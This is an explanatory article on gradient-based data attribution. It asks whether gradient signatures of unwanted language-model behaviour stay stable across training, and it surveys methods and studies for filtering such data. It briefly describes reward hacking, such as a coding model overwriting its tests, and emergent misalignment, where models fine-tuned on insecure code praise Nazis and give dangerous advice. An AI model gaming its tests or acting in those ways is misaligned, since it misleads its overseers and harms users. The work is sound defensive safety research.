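# Are the gradient signatures of unwanted behavior stable across training, seeds and kinds of misbehavior?

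## What is the gradient signature of a behavior?

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities depend on the model's billions of weights, which are adjusted during training. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction. If the examples that produce an unwanted behavior push in similar directions, that shared direction, or cluster of directions, is the behavior's gradient signature.

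Gradient signatures are attractive because harmful training data may not look harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) points out that content filters assess examples by their appearance, whereas a gradient describes what training on an example would do to the model. But a gradient is specific to one setting of the weights, and training changes the weights, so a signature measured on one version of the model may not work on a later one.

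### Loss, gradient, step

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly the model does on an example. For a prompt with an answer, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, averaged over the tokens. It is near zero when the model gives these tokens probabilities close to one, and large when it gives them very low probabilities. L(z, θ) denotes the loss on example z when the model's weights are θ.

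The per-example gradient g(z) is a vector with one entry for each weight, which gives how fast the loss on z rises as that weight increases. The vector points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. To lower the loss, a gradient step moves the weights θ in the opposite direction, to θ − η g(z), where the learning rate η is a small number such as 0.0001. Real training runs take many steps and average the gradients of a batch of examples before each one.

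Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, specialized data set after general training. Many people who fine-tune leave the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank weights added to the model's layers. This also makes the gradients much smaller and easier to handle. In *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), the adapter's gradient for a model with seven billion weights was less than 2% of the size of the model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Nearly every method below computes its gradients at checkpoints, because the weights from the steps in between no longer exist.

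### What a step on one example does to another

Let q be an example of the behavior in question, say a harmful answer. Suppose the model takes one step on some other example z. What happens to the loss on q? If the step is small, the loss surface is nearly flat over that distance, and a first-order expansion gives

L(q, θ − η g(z)) ≈ L(q, θ) − η g(q) · g(z).

A training step on z changes the loss on q by about minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training on z therefore makes the harmful answer more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative. This dot product, or the cosine of the angle between the gradients, is called the gradient similarity of z and q. It is the simplest influence score, an estimate of how much training on z promotes the behavior.

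A model with two weights shows the arithmetic. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, and its loss is half the squared error. The gradient on an example is then the error (prediction minus right answer) times the inputs. Start the weights at (0, 0), give the target q the inputs (1, 1), and let the right answer always be 1. The error is −1 on every example, so g(q) = (−1, −1). Now take one step, with learning rate 0.1, on each of four candidates in turn:

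| Example | Inputs | Gradient | Dot product with g(q) | Cosine | Predicted change in q's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | 3 | 0.95 | −0.30 | −0.255 |
| B | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | 1 | 0.32 | −0.10 | −0.095 |
| C | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | −1 | −0.32 | +0.10 | +0.105 |
| D | (6, −3) | (−6, 3) | 3 | 0.32 | −0.30 | −0.255 |

The predictions are slightly off because the loss is curved. With a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted value for A would be −0.03 and the actual value −0.02955. Example D is B with its inputs tripled. Its gradient points in the same direction as B's, and D matches A only because that gradient is long.

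The approximation is also accurate on a small real network. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 240,000 weights to classify handwritten digits. They compared predicted and actual loss changes step by step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

### Adding up a training run

One step is not a training run. The method of Pruthi and colleagues, TracIn, starts from an ideal definition: the influence of z on q is the total drop in q's loss over all the steps that used z. If each step uses one example, these influences add up exactly to the total fall in q's loss from the start of training to the end. But computing them means replaying the run with q in hand, so the practical version adds up dot products at k saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θₖ:

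score(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ g(z; θᵢ) · g(q; θᵢ).

Pruthi and colleagues assume that training visits each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant in that interval. Because the weights at the time of each visit are no longer available, they take the gradients at the first checkpoint after the visit. Each checkpoint therefore stands in for all the weights since the previous checkpoint.

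In the two-weight model, the dot product of two examples' gradients can change sign as the weights change, even though the examples stay the same. Suppose training on other data has moved the weights to (0.7, 0). The model now predicts 0.7 for q, which is too low, and 1.4 for A, which is too high. The gradients are (−0.3, −0.3) for q and (0.8, 0.4) for A, and their dot product is −0.36. At the start, a step on A lowered q's loss more than a step on any other available example, but now it raises q's loss.

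Pruthi and colleagues saw a milder effect in practice. They gave wrong labels to a tenth of the images in a standard data set, then looked for them by ranking each image's influence on its own loss, which tends to be highest for mislabeled images. They found a larger share of the mislabeled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more of the mislabeled trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. In the digit classifier, scores from a single mid-training checkpoint agreed better with the full step-by-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint did. Gradients are tiny late in training, and Pruthi and colleagues warn that using the final model alone can give noisy results.

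The derivation also idealizes training. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes, ideal TracIn assumes batches of one example and plain gradient descent, and nobody trains large models that way. Batching is the smaller problem, because a batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents TracIn in essentially its original form, but cautions that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

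### Correcting for curvature

Influence functions are older than TracIn and answer a different question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took them over from robust statistics. They asked how the finished model would differ if z had counted slightly more in training and the model had then settled into its new optimum. The change in q's loss, per unit of extra weight on z, is

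−g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H shrinks its component along sharply curved directions relative to flat ones, because a step of the same size along a sharply curved direction would raise the loss on the rest of the training data more.

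This can change the ranking of examples substantially. Suppose the training loss in the two-weight model curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The corrected scores (the expression above without its minus sign) are then 1.2 for A, −0.8 for B, −1.9 for C and −2.4 for D. Example D, which tied for first place before the correction, now ranks last.

The formula holds under strict conditions. Koh and Liang assume that the weights minimize the training loss, and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so it has a single minimum. For a simple digit classifier that meets these conditions, their predictions closely matched the result of removing an example and retraining. A large neural network meets none of them exactly. Koh and Liang therefore replace the loss around the actual weights with a convex quadratic, and they report that the scores remain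 informative. Pruthi and colleagues object that modern networks are rarely trained to anything like convergence. Influence functions thus depend more on a single checkpoint than TracIn does, because they use one set of weights, assumed to be the end point of training, to account for the whole of training.

A gradient score from a single checkpoint seems to estimate what further training from that point would do, as Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They derive both gradient similarity and influence functions as approximations to an experiment that trains the final model further with and without one example and compares the results, averaging over 100 random data orders. Gradient similarity often matched the experiment well at first, but the match worsened as the further training went on. Influence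 functions were steadier but never matched it as well as gradient similarity did at its best. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tables of numbers. If so, a gradient score predicts the effects of training soon after the checkpoint, and using it to explain earlier or much later parts of a run is extrapolation.

Reddy and colleagues drop the curvature correction because they only need to rank examples. Dropping it can change the ranking, as example D shows, but it may make little difference in practice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) filtered data with corrected and uncorrected scores and found the corrected ones only slightly better.

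### LESS and the cost of scale

Xia and colleagues adapted TracIn to language model fine-tuning. Their method, LESS, uses a handful of examples of a skill to find the training data that teach it. Researchers studying misbehavior now use LESS as a template, replacing the examples of a skill with examples of an unwanted behavior.

Language models train with Adam, an optimizer that does not simply step along the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The push that an example gives thus depends partly on the examples that came before it. LESS replaces g(z) with this Adam update, Γ(z), keeps the ordinary gradient for the target, and computes

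score(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos( g(q; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ) ),

where ηᵢ is the average learning rate in the i-th pass through the data. It is a weighted sum over checkpoints, so those from periods of fast learning count for more.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in LESS, which uses checkpoints to choose the training data even though the checkpoints depend on that data. To get around this, they first train a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the data for four passes, save a checkpoint after each pass, and compute all scores at those checkpoints. The final model, which is trained on the selected data, never passes through them. LESS therefore assumes that a short run on random data passes through states whose gradients resemble those of the real run.

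The assumption seems to be good enough to be useful. With Llama-2-7B, selecting 5% of about 270,000 examples gave an average of 49.3 on three benchmarks, against 46.0 for a random 5%. The average fell to 47.8 with one warmup checkpoint instead of four, and to 46.2 with gradients from the base model before any warmup, which is hardly better than random selection. Xia and colleagues infer that gradients change a good deal at the start of fine-tuning and less afterwards. That inference is indirect, because it relies on benchmark accuracy rather than a comparison of the gradients themselves. There is more direct evidence on how gradients drift.

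A gradient has one entry per trainable weight, so storing full gradients for several hundred thousand examples is impractical. LESS multiplies each LoRA gradient by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s, which reduces it to 8,192 numbers. The score needs only dot products, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a random projection approximately preserves them if it keeps enough dimensions. Selecting data with only 1,024 dimensions still beat random selection, though 8,192 did better. Reddy and colleagues compress further, to 64 numbers per layer, and compute gradients only in the last four blocks of the network, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs.

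Normalizing the gradients, by using the cosine instead of the dot product, deals with the problem of example D. The gradient of an answer is an average over its tokens, and Xia and colleagues found that short answers have systematically larger gradients. The plain dot product therefore favored short examples, and the models trained on them did markedly worse. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions a related complaint about TracIn, that it overestimates the influence of outliers with very large gradients. Still, the cosine is a practical fix without a derivation. A larger gradient does move the model further, and Wei and colleagues found that the dot product generally predicted further training better than the cosine. The choice also affects what "the same signature" could mean, since the cosine changes only with the gradients' direction, while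 the dot product also changes with their size.

### Turning a behavior into a target

So far q has been a single example. A behavior such as giving harmful advice is a disposition that shows up in many answers. To turn it into a vector, someone has to choose a set of examples, called the target set.

The obvious way to compute a behavior's gradient signature is to average the gradients of harmful answers. Reddy and colleagues do essentially this in one experiment. They collect a misbehaving model's answers, have another model pick out the clearly misaligned ones, and score each training example by its mean similarity to those.

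A plain average of the gradients from harmful answers, however, also includes what those answers share with any other answers, such as being in English and addressing the question. Suppose the gradients of harmful answers average to (5, 1) and those of harmless answers to the same questions average to (5, −1). A training example with gradient (3, 0), which teaches only format, has a dot product of 15 with the harmful average, while an example with gradient (1, 2), which pushes toward harm, gets only 7. Subtracting the harmless average changes the target to (0, 2), so the format example scores 0 and the harmful one 4. Reddy and colleagues describe how He and colleagues used this contrast in 2024, pairing the same instructions once with harmful answers and once with refusals.

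Paulo and colleagues use a finer contrast. They ask a misaligned model 44 questions, ten times each, and have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment. They weight each answer's gradient by its score minus the average score for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers to the same question therefore get opposite signs, and whatever their gradients share largely cancels. In most of their experiments, they compute cosines only at the last checkpoint.

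Averaging can also cancel useful parts of the gradients. If one kind of harmful answer has the gradient (3, 1) and another has (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1), and a training example with gradient (2, 0) scores zero although it strongly promotes the first kind. Clustering avoids this. To filter a large fine-tuning data set, Reddy and colleagues cluster 43,469 unsafe responses and compare each training example with the clusters' centers. LESS similarly averages within each subtask and keeps each example's highest score across subtasks.

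A signature therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of target set. Two groups may report different signatures for what they call the same behavior because one contrasted gradients and the other averaged them, or because one used the model's own misaligned answers, which exist only once the model misbehaves.

### Two misbehaviors

Much of the evidence on signatures comes from studies of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment in which Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned models on examples where the assistant answers coding requests with insecure code that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated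 to code.

One control data set pairs the same requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure answers but changes the requests, so that the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither data set made models broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational framing explains the insecure code without implying malice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggested that training on an answer puts less pressure on the model to change globally when the prompt makes that answer less surprising.

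The educational control is especially useful for studying gradients because its answers are the same code as in the insecure set, so a signature that separates the two sets cannot depend on the code alone. But the control is less clean than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when they phrased the questions to resemble the educational training prompts. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the educational runs look no better than the insecure ones in a table of judged misalignment, though the intervals are too wide to rank them. A score that places educational examples between secure and insecure ones might therefore be correct.

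Training on insecure code does not reliably produce broad misbehavior either. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it with both random seeds they tried. They note that the 20% rate in the original work came from eight questions picked afterwards for being interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Many small models therefore show little broad misbehavior for a signature to predict. Training on bad advice has a stronger effect. OLMo 3 7B, which Paulo and colleagues trained on wrong career advice, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

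The other misbehavior is reward hacking. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model produces attempts at a task and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defines it as exploiting a flaw in the reward function to get the reward without learning the intended behavior. For example, a coding model might overwrite the tests that its program has to pass. *Countdown-Code* (2026) stresses that a loophole is enough for this to happen, even if the model has no hidden agenda. Reinforcement learning also complicates gradient signatures, because the training examples are the model's own attempts, which change along with its weights.

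Filtering removes training examples whose gradients resemble the signature. It needs a reliable ranking of examples, so the signature's direction can change as long as the same examples stay near the top. Gradient routing masks gradients so that chosen data update only chosen parts of the network. Because it acts during training, any signature it relies on has to identify the unwanted examples at the step when they arrive.

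## What would count as a stable signature?

Suppose researchers compute the gradient signature of harmful advice at step 100 of a fine-tuning run and again at step 500. If they call it stable, they could mean any of five things, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| At every checkpoint, a newly computed signature separates bad examples from good ones | AUC at each checkpoint |
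| The examples keep their order | Rank correlation of old and new scores |
| The same examples stay at the top | Top-set overlap |
| The signature keeps its direction | Cosine between old and new signature |
| Acting on the old signature still changes the behavior of a newly trained model | Retraining |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores above a randomly chosen good one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance, and a value below 0.5 means the good examples tend to score higher. Rank correlation (Spearman's) is 1 if two scorings put the examples in the same order and −1 if they put them in reverse order. Top-set overlap is the share of the highest-scoring examples that two scorings have in common.

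These measures can differ on whether a signature is stable, even with four examples. In this case a and b are bad examples, c and d are good ones, and their scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1 at the old checkpoint and 3, 4, 1 and 2 at the new one. AUC is 1 at both checkpoints, but the rank correlation between them is 0.6 and the top example changes from a to b. A method that recomputes the signature at each checkpoint would separate bad from good perfectly here, but that would not show that the old scores still hold.

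Rank correlation can also miss changes at the top. If the ten highest of 1,000 examples swap places with the next ten, the rank correlation is still 0.99999, but the two top tens share no examples. A filter that removes the top ten would then remove the wrong examples, unless the next ten are just as harmful. Such swaps are most likely among near-duplicates. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, found that rankings were slightly more reproducible when training examples were grouped by the process that generated them.

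The list is not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger, because the ranking and the signature's direction can each stay the same while the other changes. If training applied the same 90-degree rotation to every gradient, all the dot products would stay the same, so the ranking would persist even though the signature's new direction would be perpendicular to its old one. The signature can also stay at (0, 1) while one training example's gradient moves from (0, 2) to (0, −2), which takes that example from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

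Two selections can also have few examples in common and still change a model in similar ways. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the gradients in LESS with those of the model's output layer, which take much less compute. For Llama-2-7B, each method picked 5,000 of 197,196 examples for each of five tasks. The two selections shared about 350 examples on average, compared with about 127 expected by chance. Yet the gradients of the selected batches were partly aligned, and models trained on the two selections performed similarly. Low overlap between the top-ranked examples therefore doesn't prove that a filter's effect has changed.

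Only retraining tests the effect directly. For a filter, this means removing the examples that the old signature flags, retraining, and comparing the result with a run that leaves out the same number of random examples. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes a general-purpose version, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and correlate the models' actual outputs with those that the influence scores predict for each subset.

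### When two directions can be compared

Cosine similarity compares two vectors entry by entry, so it is meaningful only if each entry corresponds to the same weight in both. Checkpoints of one run meet this condition. Full fine-tunes of one starting model also meet it for practical purposes, because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little from their shared starting point.

Networks trained from different random weights do not meet this condition. The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Suppose harmful answers have the gradient (3, 0), with one entry for each of two units. In a copy of the network with those units swapped, the same answers have the gradient (0, 3). The cosine between the two gradients is zero even though the networks compute the same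 function. Independently trained networks differ in more than the order of their units, so even the best reordering may not make their gradients comparable. If the networks differ in size, their gradients also have different numbers of entries.

LoRA adapters can have this problem even when they share a starting model. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. For any invertible matrix Q, the factors BQ and Q⁻¹A give the same product and therefore the same model. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradient for A is BᵀG, and after the change it is QᵀBᵀG. When Q is a rotation, the adapter's gradients rotate too. Two adapters that start from different random factors may therefore have signatures that look unrelated. Researchers can avoid this by comparing G itself, which is in the coordinates of the shared starting model. Similarly, gradients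 compressed by random projection are comparable only if the same random matrix was used for both.

When two models have no common coordinates, researchers can compare how they rank the same examples. Each model's own gradients are used to score the examples against the same target set, and only the scores are compared. Researchers can also compare similarity matrices, which list the dot product of the gradients for every pair of examples within one model. Swapping hidden units leaves this matrix unchanged.

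A common measure for this is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Schoenegger and Roth (2026) use in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Let X and Y hold the two models' gradients, one row per example, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine between the two similarity matrices, read as long vectors. It is 1 if one set of gradients is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. Even so, it does not remove every arbitrary choice in LoRA. Doubling B and halving A leaves the model unchanged, but it doubles the gradient for A and halves the gradient for B, which can alter both the similarity matrix and the ranking.

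### The component that gradients share

Even when gradients are compared in the same coordinates, a high cosine may only reflect what harmful answers share with ordinary training data, such as their format. Zhang and colleagues measured this shared component by comparing the gradients of random batches of 128 examples. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the median cosine between two batches was 0.81.

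The gradients g₁ = (9, 1) and g₂ = (9, −1) have a cosine similarity of 80/82, or about 0.98. If the average gradient of ordinary training data is (9, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1, so the two gradients differ from the average in opposite directions.

The average has to come from other data, because any two different vectors have a cosine of −1 after subtracting their own average. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from random samples outside the comparison, with a separate estimate for each batch. Subtracting the same imperfect estimate from both batches would leave the same error in both and make them look more alike than they are.

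The shared component is a bigger problem for averages than for single examples. As a rough model, let every gradient be the sum of a common part μ and an independent individual part with mean squared length σ². Averaging over m examples divides σ² by m, so the cosine between two such averages is about

|μ|² / (|μ|² + σ²/m).

A cosine of 0.81 at m = 128 implies that σ² is about 30 times |μ|². The cosine would then be about 0.03 between two single examples and about 0.97 between two averages over 1,000 examples. Most signatures are averages, so the signatures of two misbehaviors can have a raw cosine of 0.95 even if they have nothing in common beyond being averages over a lot of text.

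Centering can also change the ranking, but only when μ is subtracted from the target q. Subtracting μ from every training example lowers all dot products with q by the same amount, μ · q, so their order stays the same. Paulo and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless answers to the same questions, which is a stricter version of centering the target because it also removes what the answers share through their topic.

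### The noise ceiling

After centering, the batches that LESSER and LESS selected had a median alignment of 0.29. Two different batches from the same LESS selection reached only 0.53, so 0.29 should be compared with that rather than with 1. Random batches had an alignment with LESS of about zero, and batches chosen by the similarity of the model's internal activations had an alignment of 0.03.

The same applies to scores. A new sample of harmful answers, a new random projection or a new seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) would give somewhat different scores even if nothing had drifted. *f-INE* (2025), for instance, reports considerable variation in LESS scores across three seeds. Let r₁₁ be the correlation of one scoring with an independent repeat of itself, and r₂₂ the same for another scoring. If their errors are independent, then

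observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁₁ r₂₂).

The true correlation is at most 1, so the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed the square root. If both scorings are equally reliable, they can't be expected to agree with each other more than each agrees with its own repeat. For example, if the scores from steps 100 and 500 correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.64 with its repeat, the true correlation is about 0.94 and nearly all of the apparent drift is noise.

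The formula can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it to examine whether irrelevant context causes different language models to make mistakes on the same questions. On one benchmark the square root was at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would have produced an observed correlation of at least 0.22. The observed correlations were near zero, which noise alone could not explain.

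The weak assumption is that the errors are independent. If researchers score two checkpoints with the same 50 harmful answers, the quirks of those answers affect both results, and the agreement may be higher than the formula allows. Researchers need to repeat the test with new answers to show that the signature belongs to the behavior and not just to one sample of it.

How much the sample can matter is clear from Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They fitted a simple linear model to predict when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request, and scored 200 training examples by how one gradient step on each would shift that linear model. Then they varied the prompts used for the fit:

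- Two large sets of harmful prompts (5,326 and 3,986) gave scores with a rank correlation of 0.86 and 40 of the top 50 examples in common, though the two sets shared many prompts.
- A set that was half harmless prompts gave scores with rank correlations of only 0.63 to 0.72 with those from the harmful sets.
- Three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts disagreed even on whether refusals of harmful requests scored higher on average than answers to harmless ones. The gap ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations.

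The language model and the 200 training examples were the same throughout, so none of this variation is drift. Some of it may come from the linear model, which predicted only 64% to 70% of refusals and non-refusals correctly. The figures also may not apply to plain gradient similarity. Still, a target set of a few dozen answers, which is common in work on signatures, could well be noisier than one of 2,000 prompts.

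Retraining has a ceiling too, because two runs on the same data with different seeds behave differently. In this case only the retrained side is corrected for noise, and Vary and colleagues give the observed correlation as

true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

R is the number of models retrained on each subset of the data, and λ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of data. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model. With one retrained model per subset, even perfect influence scores would reach a correlation of only 0.48 on the image classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. With five, they would reach 0.77 and 0.96. Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate λ and correct for it, but the seed noise can't be estimated from one.

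### A stable score can still be wrong

A signature that mostly captured numbered lists could rank list-like answers first at every checkpoint and with every seed. Its ranking and top-scoring examples would persist, and only AUC and retraining would show that it was useless for finding harmful data.

Something like this may have happened in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful answers mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the training example with the highest influence on a new harmful answer was itself harmful. When half the data was harmful, it was harmful 92.5% to 95% of the time for three gradient-based methods. When 8% was harmful, that fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, no better than picking at random. Comparing the model's internal activations found a harmful example 97.7% of the time.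 In one case, a gradient-based method traced a new answer, a numbered list of steps for insider trading, to a list of ways to recycle paper.

These results are stronger evidence against crude scores than against gradients in general. Li and colleagues used cheap approximations of the curvature. Their target was a single harmful answer, and they subtracted nothing from it, so whatever it shared with harmless answers counted fully toward the score. Activations were not always reliable either. On Mistral-7B with 8% harmful data, the 20 highest-scoring examples included only 16% of the harmful ones.

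Li and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, that changes in weights need not track changes in behavior. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved the weights by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data destroyed the model's refusals. A signature is a direction, however, and equal distances don't show that the weights moved in the same direction. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about what one would expect if their weights had moved at right angles to each other. This doesn't support the idea of one harmful direction, though, because by the same rough calculation the models trained on purely harmful and on mixed data also moved nearly at right angles, and they behaved almost identically.

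Two evaluations from November 2026 are more systematic. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) first established which data a model had learned from. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical pattern, and trained again. They kept the test sentences that the model got right when trained on the full data and wrong when trained on the filtered data. For each one, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect variant, to isolate the pattern. Then they counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

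The best method's share was 86% for quantifiers after "there are", up to 51% for question word order and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and at most 35% for facts. It was 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which a simple keyword search found perfectly. Uncorrected gradient similarity, the score most often used to find misbehavior, was consistently the weakest of the three influence methods. It did better in Paulo and colleagues' filtering experiments, where the curvature correction made little difference, but those experiments concerned fine-tuning and these concern training from scratch.

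Many of the apparent misses were related to the pattern. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", so the shares understate how relevant the top examples were. The problem is more serious with facts. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date, made up 22% of the top ten and mostly overlapped with these two groups. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on normalizing the gradients, though LESS normalizes gradients to keep short answers from dominating. All of these results come from a single seed.

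Schoenegger and Roth tested whether 12 methods agree, not which scores are right. They fine-tuned seven language models on five data sets each and compared the methods' scores on 1,000 documents per model. Gradient-based methods produced similar matrices, as measured by CKA, but only moderately similar rankings. The rank correlation between gradient similarity and influence functions was negligible, as was the correlation between gradients and text embeddings. This pattern hardly changed from model to model. Methods can evidently disagree in the same way across models, so a method's consistency across models is weak evidence that it is correct.

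Schoenegger and Roth argue that one method can sometimes replace another even when their rankings correlate weakly, because gradient similarity still predicted which of two documents an influence function would score higher. But their test fits a separate model for each query, and the fitted weight can be negative. A method that ranks documents correctly for one query and in exactly the reverse order for the next would therefore pass, even though its average rank correlation would be near zero. If a filter removed the top-ranked documents, then on the reversed queries it would remove the ones the influence function scores lowest.

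Retraining can settle such questions if it includes the right control. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned their model on all 200 examples, then again without the 86 that their score flagged as counterproductive. Accuracy on a mix of harmful and harmless requests rose only from 79.5% to 80%. When two of the researchers reviewed flagged refusals by hand and removed 34, accuracy rose to 84%. But the model trained on all 200 examples refused too many harmless requests, and all 34 removed examples were refusals, so removing 34 refusals at random might also have helped. The researchers did not run that comparison.

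## Why do gradients drift during training, and how fast?

Gradients drift because they depend on two things that training changes: the model's error on an example, and how sensitive its output is to each weight. Take a model with one output f(x, θ), a right answer y, and half the squared error as its loss. Its gradient on the example is

g = (f(x, θ) − y) ∇f(x, θ).

The first factor is the error. The second, ∇f, is the sensitivity, which has an entry for each weight giving the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. The error shrinks as the model learns the example. The sensitivity stays the same only if the model is linear in its weights, or behaves as if it were.

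### When only the error changes

The two-weight model from the first section is linear, so its sensitivity equals its inputs and doesn't change during training. The dot product of q and A still changed sign, because the model went from predicting too little for A to predicting too much.

With a single output, a change in the error can only rescale or reverse the gradient. A language model's error has an entry for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the answer. Each entry is the probability the model gives that token, minus 1 if the token is the right one. Some entries shrink sooner than others, which can change the gradient's direction. If a model learns the format of an answer quickly and its content slowly, the answer's gradient is at first mostly about format and later mostly about content, even if every sensitivity stays fixed.

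The average gradient can change direction for the same reason. Suppose half the answers in a target set have the gradient (2, 0) and the other half (0, 2), so the average is (1, 1). When the model's error on the first half falls to a tenth of its original value, the average becomes (0.1, 1), whose cosine with the old average is 0.77, even though no single answer's gradient has changed direction. A behavior's signature can therefore move just because the model learns some of the target answers before others.

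### When the sensitivity changes

The smallest model that isn't linear in its weights is f = abx, with two weights a and b. It can compute the same functions as a model with a single weight w = ab, but its gradients behave differently. Its sensitivity to (a, b) is (bx, ax), so how much a change in one weight affects the output depends on the other weight.

Suppose the model trains on one example with input 1 and right answer 1.41, starting from (a, b) = (0.1, 1). Small gradient steps leave b² − a² unchanged, so the weights move along a curve from (0.1, 1) to about (1, 1.41), where the prediction is right. The sensitivity turns from (1, 0.1) to (1.41, 1), an angle of about 30 degrees (cosine 0.87). More than half of that turn, 18 degrees, happens while the prediction covers the first third of the distance to the right answer.

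If training starts instead from (0.01, 10), the first prediction is again 0.1, but the gradient turns by less than one degree. Because b is so large, a tiny change in a is enough to fit the example, and it hardly affects the sensitivities. This is the kernel regime, in which a network behaves as if it were linear in its weights. The name comes from the tangent kernel, the table of dot products between the sensitivities of every pair of examples. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) measured how far this table moves from its starting values and found that deeper networks and networks with smaller initial weights leave the kernel regime sooner.

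In f = abx, every example's gradient lies along the same line, so all of them turn together and the turn doesn't affect their ranking. This no longer holds with a second input. Suppose f = b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), starting from a = (0, 0) and b = 1, and compare two examples with inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1.2). The dot product of their sensitivities is −0.2. Training the model to fit a third example, with input (1, 0) and right answer 1.41, moves the weights to a = (1, 0) and b = 1.41, and the dot product rises to 0.6. If the right answer for both of the original examples is 2, the model's predictions for them are too low throughout, so the dot product of their gradients also goes from negative to positive. The sign changes because the network has learned to use the first input, which is the same in both examples.

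### How quickly real networks change

Image classifiers trained from random weights leave the kernel regime almost at once, so theories that assume a fixed tangent kernel describe early training poorly. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) tracked the tangent kernel across several data sets and architectures. The kernel changed very fast for the first two to three passes through the data, then more slowly, but it never stopped changing. The early change was useful learning, since after three to four passes the kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three.

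Much of the early change may be in size. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), the kernel's magnitude grew rapidly in the first passes, but its correlation with the initial kernel fell much less. The model f = abx behaves the same way. In the example above, the dot product of two sensitivities triples but the ranking doesn't change, so growth of this kind is harmless for influence scores.

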